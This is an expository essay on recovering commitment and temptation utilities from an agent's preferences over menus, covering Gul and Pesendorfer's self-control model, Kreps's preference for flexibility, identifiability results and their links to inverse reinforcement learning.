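# Recovering the Components of an Agent's Reward from Its Choices over Option Sets

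## Choices over option sets and what it means to identify a reward

Recovering the components of an agent's reward means inferring her separate motives from her choices. The best-studied case has two motives: what the agent wants on reflection, and what attracts her at the moment of choice. Decision theorists describe such an agent with two utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every option. The commitment utility, *u*, ranks options for an agent who can bind herself to one in advance. The temptation utility, *v*, measures how strongly each option pulls at the moment of choice. An observer sees what the agent does but neither utility function. Economists have worked on versions of this problem since the 1950s. Machine learning researchers face a closely related problem when they try to infer a reward function, the numerical score that an agent acts to maximise, from the agent's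 behaviour.

### Choosing a menu, then choosing from it

In the economic theory, the agent picks a menu, meaning a set of options, at one date and takes one option from it at a later date. The standard example, from *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001), is lunch. In the morning a person prefers a vegetarian dish, *x*, to a hamburger, *y*, but by noon she will crave the hamburger. She picks her menu in the morning. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish is the singleton menu {*x*}, which commits her to *x*. She could also choose {*y*}, or {*x*, *y*}, which leaves her to choose between the dishes at noon.

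Suppose an observer sees only the noon choices. If the agent eats the hamburger, the observer records "*y* over *x*", as they would for somebody who likes hamburgers and has no regrets. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, make this point about a person struggling with high-calorie meals, whose later choices look like those of an ordinary maximiser with a taste for calories. A morning ranking of the two dishes doesn't help either, since a contented vegetarian would also put *x* first. Two options have only two possible strict rankings, and a person without temptation could give either.

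The menu with both dishes supplies the missing comparison. The contented vegetarian finds {*x*, *y*} as good as {*x*}, because she will ignore the hamburger. If someone strictly prefers {*x*} to {*x*, *y*}, the presence of *y* makes her worse off. We can then infer what she expects to do at noon from where she ranks {*y*}. If {*x*, *y*} is no better than {*y*}, she expects to give in. If {*x*} is better than {*x*, *y*} and {*x*, *y*} is better than {*y*}, the natural reading is that she expects to eat the vegetarian dish but to be somewhat worse off for having to resist the hamburger.

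In the lecture slides *Preference for Commitment*, Dean (2022) describes a dieter who shows both patterns. Salad alone is worth 4 to the dieter, fish alone 2 and a burger alone 1. A menu of salad and fish is worth 3, so the dieter resists the fish but loses 1 by doing so. A menu of salad and a burger is worth only 1, the same as the burger alone. The strict pattern can also arise without self-control, though self-control is the natural reading. Dean describes a person who has no self-control and thinks there is an even chance of being tempted. That person values {*x*, *y*} halfway between {*x*} and {*y*}, which is the same strict pattern.

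The idea that a person might want fewer options is older than the menu framework. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives future pleasures less weight the further off they are. Unless the discount rate is constant, the plan that is best today will generally not be best tomorrow, and the consumer will drop it. A consumer who foresees this can precommit by closing off future options, as Odysseus does in Strotz's epigraph, or can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz thought people would even pay to precommit, as he did himself by taking his salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine and earned the interest. He was puzzled that precommitment is not more common, and his explanation was that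 people are uncertain about their tastes and opportunities, so they will pay to keep options open.

### The standard benchmark and Kreps's departure from it

An agent with neither temptation nor uncertainty values a menu at the utility of its best option:

V(A) = max of u(a) over all options a in A.

Adding an option never makes a menu worse for this agent. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then merging the two gives a menu exactly as good as A, since the best option has not changed. With temptation, the merged menu can be worse than A, but not better.

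Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents who break it in the other direction. Someone who must decide now about a drink to have on a date months away may prefer the menu {cocoa, lemonade} to either drink alone. No single utility function explains that. Kreps showed that an agent who never dislikes a larger menu, and who meets some further mild conditions, behaves as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes. Her value for a menu takes the form

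V(A) = sum over s of [ max of U(a, s) over all options a in A ],

where each *s* is a subjective state, one of the tastes she may turn out to have. She picks a menu, learns her taste, and then takes the best option by that taste. The states are the theorist's inference from the ranking of menus. Nobody observes them.

An agent's tastes are hard to infer from her choices over menus when the options are plain items such as dishes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, take an agent who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones and give two sets of tastes that both explain this preference.

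| Option | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| b₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the *s* tastes, every menu of one option has value 4, every pair has value 5 and the full menu has value 6. With the *t* tastes, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets of tastes rank the menus the same way, but they have no taste in common, because every *s* taste contains a tie and no *t* taste does.

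The reward is even harder to identify when the model allows for temptation by giving some tastes negative weight. The agent foresees that she will follow such a taste and wishes she would not. Dekel and colleagues construct a ranking of the seven menus that can be formed from three options, and this ranking has two explanations. One taste has a weight of +2 in the first and −1 in the second, so an observer could not tell from the ranking whether the agent welcomes that taste or wants protection from it.

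### Lotteries, mixtures and independence

The remedy is to let menus contain lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. An agent has expected-utility preferences if she values each lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

Choices between lotteries reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between an agent's utilities, as well as their order. Suppose an agent ranks salad above fish and fish above a burger. Utilities of 4, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1, and any other descending list. Suppose she then chooses between fish for certain and a gamble that yields salad with probability α and a burger otherwise. She is indifferent at α = 1/3 if her utilities are 4, 2 and 1, and at α = 1/99 if they are 100, 2 and 1. The α at which she is indifferent therefore fixes where fish lies between the other two. Only the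 unit and the zero point of the scale remain undetermined, so *cu* + *d*, for any positive *c* and any *d*, represents her choices as well as *u* does. Decision theorists call such a utility unique up to scale and an added constant.

Doing the same with menus requires a way to mix them. The mixture αA + (1 − α)B is the menu of all lotteries that give some option of A with probability α and some option of B with probability 1 − α. For instance, an even mixture of {salad, burger} and {fish} contains one lottery with an even chance of salad or fish and another with an even chance of burger or fish. The independence axiom states that if A is better than B, then αA + (1 − α)C is better than αB + (1 − α)C for every menu C and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

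This axiom is stronger than the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent will face menu A or menu C, and she sees the result before she chooses at noon. The usual argument for independence applies, because C is equally likely whether the alternative is A or B and so should not affect how she compares them. In a mixed menu, however, she chooses before the coin is tossed. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore also assume that she does not care when the uncertainty resolves. Dekel and colleagues instead assume she is sure that her later preferences will satisfy ordinary independence. Either assumption could fail for real cravings. For example, someone who cannot resist a burger within reach, but easily resists a one-in-two chance of one, may violate the axiom.

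If the axiom holds, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity, there is a utility U over menus that is linear in mixtures: U(αA + (1 − α)B) = αU(A) + (1 − α)U(B). Its values on singleton menus give the commitment utility, *u*(*x*) = U({*x*}), up to scale and a constant. Identifying the temptation utility requires a further axiom, which Gul and Pesendorfer add in their representation theorem.

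Lotteries also separate the two accounts in the table. Suppose one menu contains b₁ and an even chance of b₂ or b₃, and a second menu adds an even chance of b₁ or b₂. On the *s* tastes both menus have value 5, so the agent is indifferent. On the *t* tastes the value rises from 4.5 to 5, because an agent with taste t₂ would take the added lottery. Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of tastes is essentially unique provided each taste is an expected utility. Instead of full independence, it is enough to assume continuity, some basic consistency, and that letting the agent randomise over a menu's items doesn't change the menu's value.

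### What it means for a component to be identifiable

In statistics, whether an unknown parameter can be recovered depends on the model that links each of its values to a distribution of data. On the usual view, which Basse and Bojinov (2020) report in *A general theory of identification*, the parameter is identifiable if no two values lead to the same distribution. This definition does not depend on sample size. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks what one would know about the parameter if one knew the entire population from which the data come.

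Let θ be a full list of components, such as the pair (*u*, *v*), and let *f* be the model that turns θ into predicted choices, such as a ranking of all menus. Two lists θ and θ′ are equivalent if *f*(θ) = *f*(θ′). All the lists equivalent to θ form its equivalence class, and no amount of data of that kind can narrow the search further than this class. A component is identifiable if it is the same for every list in a class, apart from transformations named in advance as harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines identifiability in the same way for reward functions. In its terms, a source of data determines the reward R "up to T" when two rewards produce the same data if and only if some transformation in the set T turns one into the other.

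What it means to identify a reward depends heavily on which transformations T includes. Including multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant is usually harmless. For an agent whose reward depends on which of four states she is in, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as one reward in different units. But Lewbel warns that fixing the scale arbitrarily is harmless only if the quantity of interest does not depend on it, and willingness to pay does. An observer who wants to know which lunch the agent would commit to can ignore the units of *u*, but one who wants to know how many dollars she would pay to keep hamburgers off the menu has to measure utility against money. When the reward has two components, *u* and *v*, multiplying both by the same number only changes the units. If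 the agent weighs one against the other, however, multiplying them by different numbers changes which temptations she can resist.

Relabelling the states is another harmless transformation. The index *s* in Kreps's formula only labels tastes, so swapping two labels doesn't change any prediction. The labelling matters when the observer wants to say which component is the temptation, because the numbering doesn't show this.

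The *s* and *t* tastes in the two halves of the table differ by more than a change of units or numbering. Because one taste's weight could be +2 or −1, the choices don't determine whether the agent wants flexibility or commitment. Even this kind of ambiguity can be bounded. In Lewbel's example of household budgets, if food takes up an average share β of spending, the unobserved share of clothing must lie between 0 and 1 − β. For rewards, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of a class by the greatest distance between any two of its members.

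The same definitions let us compare kinds of data. One source is at least as informative as another if any two lists of components that agree on the first also agree on the second. A ranking of all menus is at least as informative as a ranking of singleton menus because it includes that ranking. The lunch example shows that it is strictly more informative, because the contented vegetarian and the tempted diner agree about {*x*} and {*y*} but disagree about {*x*, *y*}.

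Whether a component is identifiable depends on *f*. Skalse and Abate doubt that any simple model fully captures how human preferences lead to behaviour, so in practice *f* will be partly wrong. If the agent does not choose as *f* assumes, the estimate of a component can be badly wrong even when that component is identifiable under *f*.

### The kinds of data

Choices of menus record which sets of options an agent would rather face, before she picks anything from them. Choices from menus record what she picks once the set is fixed, which may vary between occasions. Behaviour over time consists of the actions an agent takes as she moves from state to state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from this behaviour, although some changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, leave the best behaviour unchanged. Pairwise comparisons record which of two things a person prefers. Skalse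 and colleagues, for example, model preferences between two sequences of actions as an ordering by total discounted reward.

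## Recovering commitment and temptation utilities from a ranking of menus

The agent's ranking of singleton menus gives the commitment utility *u*. To recover the temptation utility *v*, Gul and Pesendorfer add an axiom about how the agent ranks two menus and their union. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity, and independence, this axiom makes *v* identifiable, usually in the same units as *u*.

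### Set betweenness

The menu A ∪ B contains every option of A and every option of B. Set betweenness requires that if A is at least as good as B, then A ∪ B is no better than A and no worse than B. An agent without temptation satisfies this because A ∪ B is exactly as good as A for her. A dieter who ranks a salad bar above a burger van may rank a food court that has both below the salad bar, because the burgers would tempt her. Under set betweenness, though, she can't rank the food court below the burger van alone.

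Gul and Pesendorfer justify the axiom with three assumptions about temptation: an option the agent doesn't choose never makes her better off, options have a fixed order from least to most tempting, and only the most tempting option on the menu affects her.

Suppose she would take *x* from the combined menu, and *y* is the most tempting item on it. The original menu that contains *x* is at least as good as the combined one, because she can take *x* there and faces no greater temptation. The original menu that contains *y* is no better than the combined one, because anything she would take from it is also on the combined menu, and *y* is the most tempting item on both. So the value of the combined menu lies between the values of the two original menus.

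The continuity axiom requires that if menu A is strictly better than menu B, A stays better when the options on either menu change very slightly. This excludes agents who can never resist temptation.

### The representation and the self-control cost

Gul and Pesendorfer's Theorem 1 states that a ranking of menus satisfies the four axioms if and only if there are continuous expected utilities *u* and *v* such that

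U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

represents it. On a singleton menu the two *v* terms cancel and leave U({*x*}) = *u*(*x*). For larger menus it helps to rearrange the formula:

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) − c(x, A)], where c(x, A) = max over y in A of v(y) − v(x).

The term *c*(*x*, A) is the self-control cost. It is zero if the agent takes the most tempting option and positive if she takes anything less tempting. She gets the commitment utility of what she eats minus this cost.

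The formula also suggests that at noon she will take the option with the highest *u* + *v*. This is a prediction, because a ranking of menus contains no noon choices. To support it, Gul and Pesendorfer extend the agent's preferences to pairs of a menu and a choice from that menu. They prove that, under assumptions close to the three above, an agent with self-control maximises *u* + *v*.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) point out in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the formula is a special case of the models that give some tastes negative weight. It has one positive taste, *u* + *v*, and one negative taste, *v*. The commitment utility, *u*, is the first minus the second.

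We can apply the formula to a version of Dean's dieter example in which fish is slightly more tempting, so that the menu of salad and fish is worth 2.5 to her instead of 3.

| Option | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

She chooses the salad from {salad, fish}, because 4 is more than 3.5, and incurs a self-control cost of 1.5. The menu is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. She chooses the burger from {salad, burger} and incurs no self-control cost, so that menu is still worth 1.

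She would give something up to have the fish taken off the first menu, even though she was never going to eat it. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent exercises self-control at a menu exactly when she strictly prefers some smaller menu from which she would make the same choice. They conclude that if resisting temptation takes effort, people may pay a premium for an illiquid asset even when they would have left the money alone. If people commit only to stop themselves from spending, the asset is worth a premium only when it actually stops them.

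### Reading the two utilities off the ranking

An observer sees only how the dieter ranks menus, and recovers the numbers 2.5 and 1 from lotteries. Salad is her best commitment and a burger her worst, and every menu ranks between them. For each menu, the observer looks for the lottery between salad and a burger that she would find exactly as good if she had to commit to it. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, call this lottery the menu's singleton equivalent. For {salad, fish}, it is an even chance of salad or a burger. If we set the value of salad at 4 and that of a burger at 1, {salad, fish} is worth 2.5. The same method puts fish alone at 2, so the singleton menus give *u* directly: 4 for salad, 2 for fish and 1 for a burger.

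For *v*, the observer needs a pair of options at which the agent resists temptation. Salad and fish are such a pair, because {salad} is better than {salad, fish}, which is better than {fish}. In this model, that pattern has only one explanation. If a single option had both the highest *u* + *v* and the highest *v*, the menu would be exactly as good as that option alone. So salad has the higher *u* + *v* and fish has the higher *v*. The menu's value must be *u*(salad) + *v*(salad) − *v*(fish), and since it is 1.5 less than the value of salad alone, fish is 1.5 more tempting than salad. (Other models explain the same ranking differently.)

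The pair of salad and burger is much less informative. The dieter gives in, so the menu is worth 1 whether the burger's temptation utility is 4 or 40. The observer learns only that the burger's temptation utility exceeds the salad's by at least 3, because with a smaller gap she would have resisted.

Gul and Pesendorfer get round this by keeping the pair she can resist and adding a little of the third option to the tempting one. Let *a* be the option she takes and *b* the one that tempts her. For any option *x* and a small probability δ, they define

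v(x) = (1/δ) [ U({a, b}) − U({a, (1 − δ)b + δx}) ].

As long as she still takes *a* and the mixture is still more tempting than *a*, the menu's value changes only through the mixture's temptation utility. Dividing this change by δ gives the change for a full unit of *x*.

In the example, let *a* be salad, *b* fish, *x* a burger and δ = 0.2. The dieter now chooses between salad and a lottery that yields fish with probability 0.8 and a burger with probability 0.2. The lottery has *u* = 1.8 and *v* = 2.0. Their sum is 3.8, less than salad's 4, so she still takes the salad, and the menu is worth 4 − 2.0 = 2.0. An observer would find her indifferent between this menu and fish alone. Replacing fish with the lottery lowers the menu's value by 0.5, so *v*(burger) − *v*(fish) = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Mixing 20% salad into the fish instead raises the menu's value to 2.8, and the formula gives −1.5 for salad.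 The temptation utilities are therefore −1.5 for salad, 0 for fish and 2.5 for the burger, which are the table's values minus 1.5.

The method fails if δ is too large. Suppose the lottery is half fish and half burger. Its *u* + *v* is 4.25, so she takes the lottery, and the menu is worth only the lottery's commitment utility, 1.5. The formula would then give a gap of 2.0 between burger and fish, which is too small. We can detect this error from the ranking, because the menu is exactly as good as the lottery alone. In this example, the method works for any burger share below one third.

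A suitable pair may also be hard to find among plain dishes. If the dieter's temptation utilities double to 0, 3 and 8, she gives in at every pair of dishes. But she resists temptation when the menu contains fish and a gamble that yields salad with probability 0.65 and a burger otherwise. The gamble has *u* = 2.95 and *v* = 2.8, so fish, with *v* = 3, is slightly more tempting. She still chooses the gamble, because its *u* + *v* is 5.75 and that of fish is 5. The menu is worth 2.75, strictly between the value of the gamble alone and that of fish alone, so the observer can start from this pair.

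It doesn't matter which pair the observer starts from. Gul and Pesendorfer use independence to show that *v* is an expected utility, that every small enough δ gives the same answer, and that two different starting pairs give values of *v* that differ only by a constant. They also show that pairs are all the observer needs. For any finite menu,

U(A) = max over x in A of [ min over y in A of U({x, y}) ],

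which follows from applying set betweenness repeatedly. The menu of all three dishes is worth 1, for example, the same as {salad, burger}. Once the observer knows how the agent ranks pairs and singletons, larger menus add no information about *u* and *v*, though they can still show that she violates the axioms.

Recovering these utilities depends on lotteries. *The Simple Theory of Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) studies a finite set of options instead and obtains only an ordinal analogue of the representation.

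### Agents who never resist

Some agents never resist temptation, whichever lotteries the observer tries. Such an agent always takes the most tempting option, and she values a menu at the commitment utility of that option:

U(A) = max of u(x) over the options x in A for which v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in A.

If several options tie for most tempting, she takes the one she would rather have committed to. She behaves like Strotz's consistent planner.

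Gul and Pesendorfer treat her as a limiting case. If *v* is multiplied by a number *k* while *u* stays fixed, resisting temptation reduces utility more as *k* grows. For the original dieter, the utility of the menu {salad, fish} falls from 2.5 at *k* = 1 to 2 at *k* = 4/3. For larger *k*, she eats the fish and the menu's utility stays at 2.

In the limit, the agent violates the continuity axiom. Suppose she has the *u* and *v* in the table, and her menu contains fish and a gamble that yields a burger with probability *p* and salad otherwise. The gamble's temptation utility is 4*p*, and that of fish is 1.5. When *p* is below 0.375, fish is more tempting, so she eats it and the menu is worth 2. At *p* = 0.375 the two are equally tempting, she takes the gamble, and the menu's value jumps to 2.875. For the dieter with self-control, the value of the same menu rises smoothly to 2.875, because the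 utility lost by resisting the fish shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 0.375.

Theorem 3 replaces the continuity axiom with three weaker conditions that permit jumps of this kind. A ranking satisfies these conditions and the other axioms if and only if it has either the self-control representation or the representation for an agent who never resists temptation.

The observer can also use the jump to measure *v* for this agent. Since fish is exactly as tempting as a gamble with a 37.5% chance of a burger, it lies 37.5% of the way from salad to burger on the scale of temptation. Similar comparisons place every other option on that scale. None of them connects the scale to *u*, because temptation determines what she eats and the menu's value then depends only on *u*.

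### What the ranking leaves undetermined

Theorem 4 states how far the ranking determines the two utilities. It applies when (*u*, *v*) represents a regular ranking, meaning that neither utility is constant and *v* is not an affine transformation of *u* (a multiple of *u* plus a constant).

- If the agent has self-control, another pair (*u*′, *v*′) represents the same ranking if and only if *u*′ = α*u* + β₁ and *v*′ = α*v* + β₂ for some α > 0 and some constants β₁ and β₂.
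- If she has no self-control, (*u*′, *v*′) represents the same ranking if and only if *u*′ = α₁*u* + β₁ and *v*′ = α₂*v* + β₂ for some positive α₁ and α₂ and some constants β₁ and β₂.

With self-control, then, the two utilities share one scale. Multiplying only *v* by 2 changes the ranking, because the dieter now gives in to the fish and {salad, fish} becomes no better than fish alone. Without self-control, each utility can be rescaled separately, so the ranking doesn't determine how strong temptation is relative to *u*.

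The proof of the shared scale uses a simple exchange rate. Take a pair at which the agent resists, and find the gamble between the two options that is as good as the menu. For {salad, fish} this gamble yields salad with probability 0.25 and fish with probability 0.75, since 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. Writing γ for the probability of salad, the representation implies that

(1 − γ) [u(salad) − u(fish)] = v(fish) − v(salad).

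The gap in temptation utility is therefore three quarters of the gap in commitment utility, so the utility the dieter loses by resisting the fish is half the difference between committing to salad and committing to a burger. Both ratios describe the dieter's preferences, because they stay the same whatever units the observer picks.

The constants β₁ and β₂ are separate, so it makes no sense to ask whether *u*(fish) is larger than *v*(fish). Only differences in *u* and differences in *v* are comparable.

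Regularity matters because its failure can make the strength of temptation disappear even for an agent who fits the self-control formula.

If *u* is constant, every menu has the same value, and the ranking contains no information about *v* at all.

If *v* is constant, the agent has no temptation and values each menu at its best option. An agent with *v* = *ku* for any positive *k* also values each menu this way, because the formula gives (1 + *k*) max *u* − *k* max *u* = max *u*. An observer therefore can't distinguish a person without cravings from one who craves exactly what she approves of, however strong her cravings.

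The remaining case is an agent who craves exactly what she disapproves of, with *v* = −*ku*. If *k* is 1 or more, the formula values every menu at its worst option, so the observer can learn only that *k* is at least 1. Lipman and Pesendorfer call this preference improper, since the agent never benefits from an additional option. If *k* is between 0 and 1, a menu is worth (1 − *k*) times the *u* of its best option plus *k* times the *u* of its worst, so the observer can work out *k* from the ranking. The regularity condition is therefore slightly stronger than necessary for an agent with self-control. With only two outcomes, any *v* is an affine transformation of any non-constant *u*, so a regular ranking needs at least three outcomes.

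Behaviourally, a ranking is regular if the agent sometimes, but not always, wants to commit. More exactly, some menus must contain a smaller menu that she strictly prefers, while some other menu must be no worse than any smaller menu inside it and strictly better than at least one of its options alone.

### Comparing two agents

An observer with two people's rankings of menus may want to know which has the bigger problem with temptation. Comparing utilities across people is usually meaningless because each person's scale is arbitrary, so Gul and Pesendorfer instead compare the menus at which each person has a conflict.

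They define one agent as having greater preference for commitment than another if, whenever the other agent strictly prefers some subset of a menu to the whole menu, she also strictly prefers some subset of it. By Theorem 8, for regular rankings this holds exactly when the indifference curves of the second agent's utilities, *u*₂ and *v*₂, are each a convex combination of those of the first agent's utilities, *u*₁ and *v*₁. It is easy to see why this condition is sufficient. If *u*₁ and *v*₁ are both highest at the same option on a menu, the first agent has no conflict there. Any weighted average of *u*₁ and *v*₁ is also highest at that option, so the second agent has no conflict either.

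Similarly, one agent is said to have more self-control than another if she exercises it at every menu where the other does. Theorem 9 shows that, for regular rankings with self-control, agent 1 has more self-control than agent 2 exactly when the indifference curves of *u*₂ + *v*₂ and of *v*₂ are each a convex combination of those of *u*₁ + *v*₁ and *v*₁. The utility that governs agent 2's choices is then closer to her temptation utility.

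Wanting commitment is a different trait from lacking self-control. If the dieter's temptation utilities doubled, the indifference curves of *v* would not change, so she would want to commit at exactly the same menus. But *u* + 2*v* is closer to *v* than *u* + *v* is, so she would have less self-control and would eat the fish at {salad, fish}. Neither trait gives a complete ranking of people. For example, if one person craves burgers and another craves cigarettes, each may want commitment where the other does not.

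Dean observes that the model does not distinguish between the second woman having stronger cravings and her having a weaker will. Two people with the same *u* and the same *v* behave identically, so one cannot have more willpower than the other. Dean mentions an alternative model by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren that has a separate, fixed willpower parameter, *w*. In their model, the agent picks the option with the highest *u* among those whose temptation utility is within *w* of the maximum.

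### What set betweenness rules out

Gul and Pesendorfer chose set betweenness partly for simplicity, and they list several kinds of temptation that violate it. Temptations may add up, so that combining two menus makes a menu worse than either one. Temptation may also be random, so that combining two menus can change the odds of what the agent eats.

Dekel and colleagues think such cases are too common to set aside. In one of their examples, a dieter wants to eat broccoli but may be tempted by chocolate cake and potato chips. It seems natural for her to rank {broccoli} first, then {broccoli, cake} and {broccoli, chips}, and {broccoli, cake, chips} last. She may not know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty, or she may find two snacks harder to resist than one. Either way, she ranks the menu with both snacks below each of the two menus that combine to form it, which violates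 set betweenness. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, only the most tempting snack counts, so adding a second snack that is no more tempting can't make the menu worse.

Another of their examples is about compromise. The dieter can have broccoli, low-fat frozen yogurt or ice cream. She prefers {broccoli, yogurt} to yogurt alone, since she might stick to her diet. She also prefers {broccoli, ice cream, yogurt} to {broccoli, ice cream}, because if she craves something sweet she can have the yogurt. Set betweenness and independence together rule out having both preferences. If adding broccoli to yogurt helps her, then in the model she is certain to choose broccoli over yogurt, so adding yogurt to a menu that already has broccoli can only tempt her.

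This dieter's ranking makes sense if she is unsure whether temptation will strike. Dekel and colleagues reproduce it with a single *v* by assuming that, with probability one half, she is tempted as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, and otherwise she follows *u*.

Set betweenness also excludes agents who deceive themselves. Lipman and Pesendorfer give the example of a person choosing how many times a month to exercise. She prefers a menu of 0 or 5 sessions to a menu of 0 or 10, but she likes a menu of 0, 5 or 10 best because she believes she might go 10 times, even though she will go 5. This violates the axiom because she ranks the combined menu above both of the others. Agents who want flexibility because they don't know their future tastes, as in Kreps's model, violate it in the same way.

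An observer can fit *u* and *v* to any of these people only by ignoring part of the ranking. The observer can detect the violations by asking about menus of three or more options, since none of the snack examples could arise with only two dishes.

### Self-control costs that are not linear

The shared scale in Theorem 4 also depends on independence, and there are reasons to doubt that axiom when temptation is present. Dean gives the example of a dieter who can resist fish in favour of salad, and a burger in favour of fish. The model then implies that she can resist a burger in favour of salad, which many people would find much harder than the other two.

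In *Uphill Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka keep set betweenness and weaken independence, so that small acts of resistance can be disproportionately easier than large ones. The value of a menu becomes

U(A) = max over x in A of [ u(x) − φ( max over y in A of v(y) − v(x) ) ],

where φ is an increasing function that is convex over the range in which the agent exercises self-control. Gul and Pesendorfer's model is the case in which φ is a straight line.

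Noor and Takeoka prove that *u* and *v* are then each unique up to a positive multiplier and a constant, but the two multipliers can differ. If the observer stretches the scale of *v*, φ shrinks to compensate. The ranking still determines how much utility, in units of *u*, the agent loses by resisting at each menu where it does resist. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, forgoing one unit of *v* lowers utility by one unit of *u* by construction, so *u* and *v* share a single scale.

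An observer can use the recovery method to test whether the cost of self-control is linear. In the lunch example, mixing 10% burger into the fish lowers the value of {salad, fish} by 0.25, and mixing in 20% lowers it by 0.5. If the drop at 20% were more than twice the drop at 10%, and the dieter still took the salad in both cases, the cost would be convex. An observer who still applied the formula would get a different *v* for every δ.

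An observer can recover the scale of temptation, *v*, on its own under much weaker assumptions. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, study agents whose self-control weakens when something very tempting is on the menu. A dieter might skip dessert if the only dessert is a small piece of cake, but take the small piece if there is also a large one. To obtain *v*, they need independence only for commitments, plus two conditions on which options tempt which. First, if *y* tempts *x*, then *y* must still tempt *x* after both are mixed with the same third option. Second, a mixture of two tempting options must be tempting, and a mixture of two options that don't tempt must not be.

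Given these conditions, a basic form of continuity and set betweenness for pairs, there is an expected utility *v* such that, whenever the agent would rather commit to *x* than to *y*, she strictly prefers {*x*} to {*x*, *y*} if and only if *v*(*y*) is greater than *v*(*x*). If at least one option tempts her, this *v* is unique up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. So an observer who doubts full independence can still rank options by how tempting they are and compare the differences. To say how much the agent suffers from resisting temptation, the observer needs a further assumption about that suffering.

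### Whether u and v deserve their names

The theorems yield two functions, and calling them "commitment" and "temptation" utilities is an interpretation. In one application that Lipman and Pesendorfer discuss, *v* represents social pressure and ranks giving higher than the other utility does. A person who would rather keep her money, but finds it painful to refuse a beggar face to face, crosses the street, which in the model counts as avoiding a temptation to give.

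People can prefer smaller menus for reasons other than temptation. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) notes that commitment can also protect a person from regret, and cites Sarver (2008), who derived anticipated regret from preferences over menus of lotteries. Dekel and colleagues concede that a ranking of menus can be consistent with temptation but cannot prove that an agent was tempted.

Reading *u* off singleton menus also assumes that the agent is not tempted when she ranks them. *Temptation and Revealed Preference* (Noor, 2011) drops this assumption. Noor's agent has a stable view of what she should choose, but menus that contain tempting options are themselves tempting to her. If the dieter already craves a burger in the morning, she may rank {burger} above {salad}, and an observer who takes her singleton ranking as *u* will record part of her temptation as her considered judgement.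 Temptation may also lead her to turn down a chance to commit, so Noor has to give up the idea that temptation creates a preference for commitment.

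## Several temptations and the relabelling of components

The dieter who fears both chocolate cake and potato chips does not fit Gul and Pesendorfer's model, which has only one temptation utility. The additive model that Dekel and colleagues published in 2001 allows any number of them. A ranking of menus determines its components almost as precisely as it determines *u* and *v*. The ranking reveals less about which components belong together, which an observer needs to know to separate the agent's considered judgement from her temptations.

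### The additive representation

With finitely many subjective states, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = sum over i of [ max of wᵢ(x) over x in A ] − sum over j of [ max of vⱼ(x) over x in A ].

Each wᵢ and each vⱼ is an expected utility. The agent gains when the menu offers something better by one of the *w*s, called positive states, and loses when it offers something better by one of the *v*s, called negative states. On a singleton menu every maximum falls on the same option, so the commitment utility *u* is the sum of the *w*s minus the sum of the *v*s.

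Without negative states, this is Kreps's formula, and adding options never makes a menu worse for the agent. Gul and Pesendorfer's model has one positive state, *w* = *u* + *v*, and one negative state, *v*. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* shows that set betweenness splits into two conditions, each of which limits the number of one kind of state. One positive state is enough if combining two menus never gives a menu better than the better of the two, and one negative state is enough if combining them never gives a menu worse than the worse of the two.

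We can therefore infer a minimum number of states from simple rankings. The cake-and-chips dieter ranks the menu with both snacks below each menu with one snack, so she has at least two negative states. The dieter who wants frozen yogurt on the menu as a compromise must have at least two positive states, because with only one positive state she would always choose broccoli over yogurt.

Independence, continuity and the usual ordering conditions do not guarantee an additive representation when there are infinitely many states, contrary to the 2001 theorem. In a 2007 correction, Dekel and colleagues, now joined by Todd Sarver, construct a ranking from an infinite sequence of positive states that approach a single taste, each offset by an equal negative weight on that taste. Neighbouring tastes nearly cancel, so the values of menus stay finite and change continuously. But the total negative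 weight is infinite, and no additive representation fits. The corrected theorem adds an axiom that limits how fast a menu's value can change as its options change. This axiom is unnecessary if the number of states is finite or if the agent never dislikes a larger menu. The rest of this section assumes finitely many states.

### What the ranking determines

Some states are redundant, and the observer has to remove them first. A constant state adds the same amount to every menu. Two positive states that rank all lotteries the same way have the same best option in any menu, so the observer can merge them into one. A positive and a negative state that rank lotteries the same way partly cancel. This is why an observer can't recover the strength of cravings in someone who craves exactly what she approves of.

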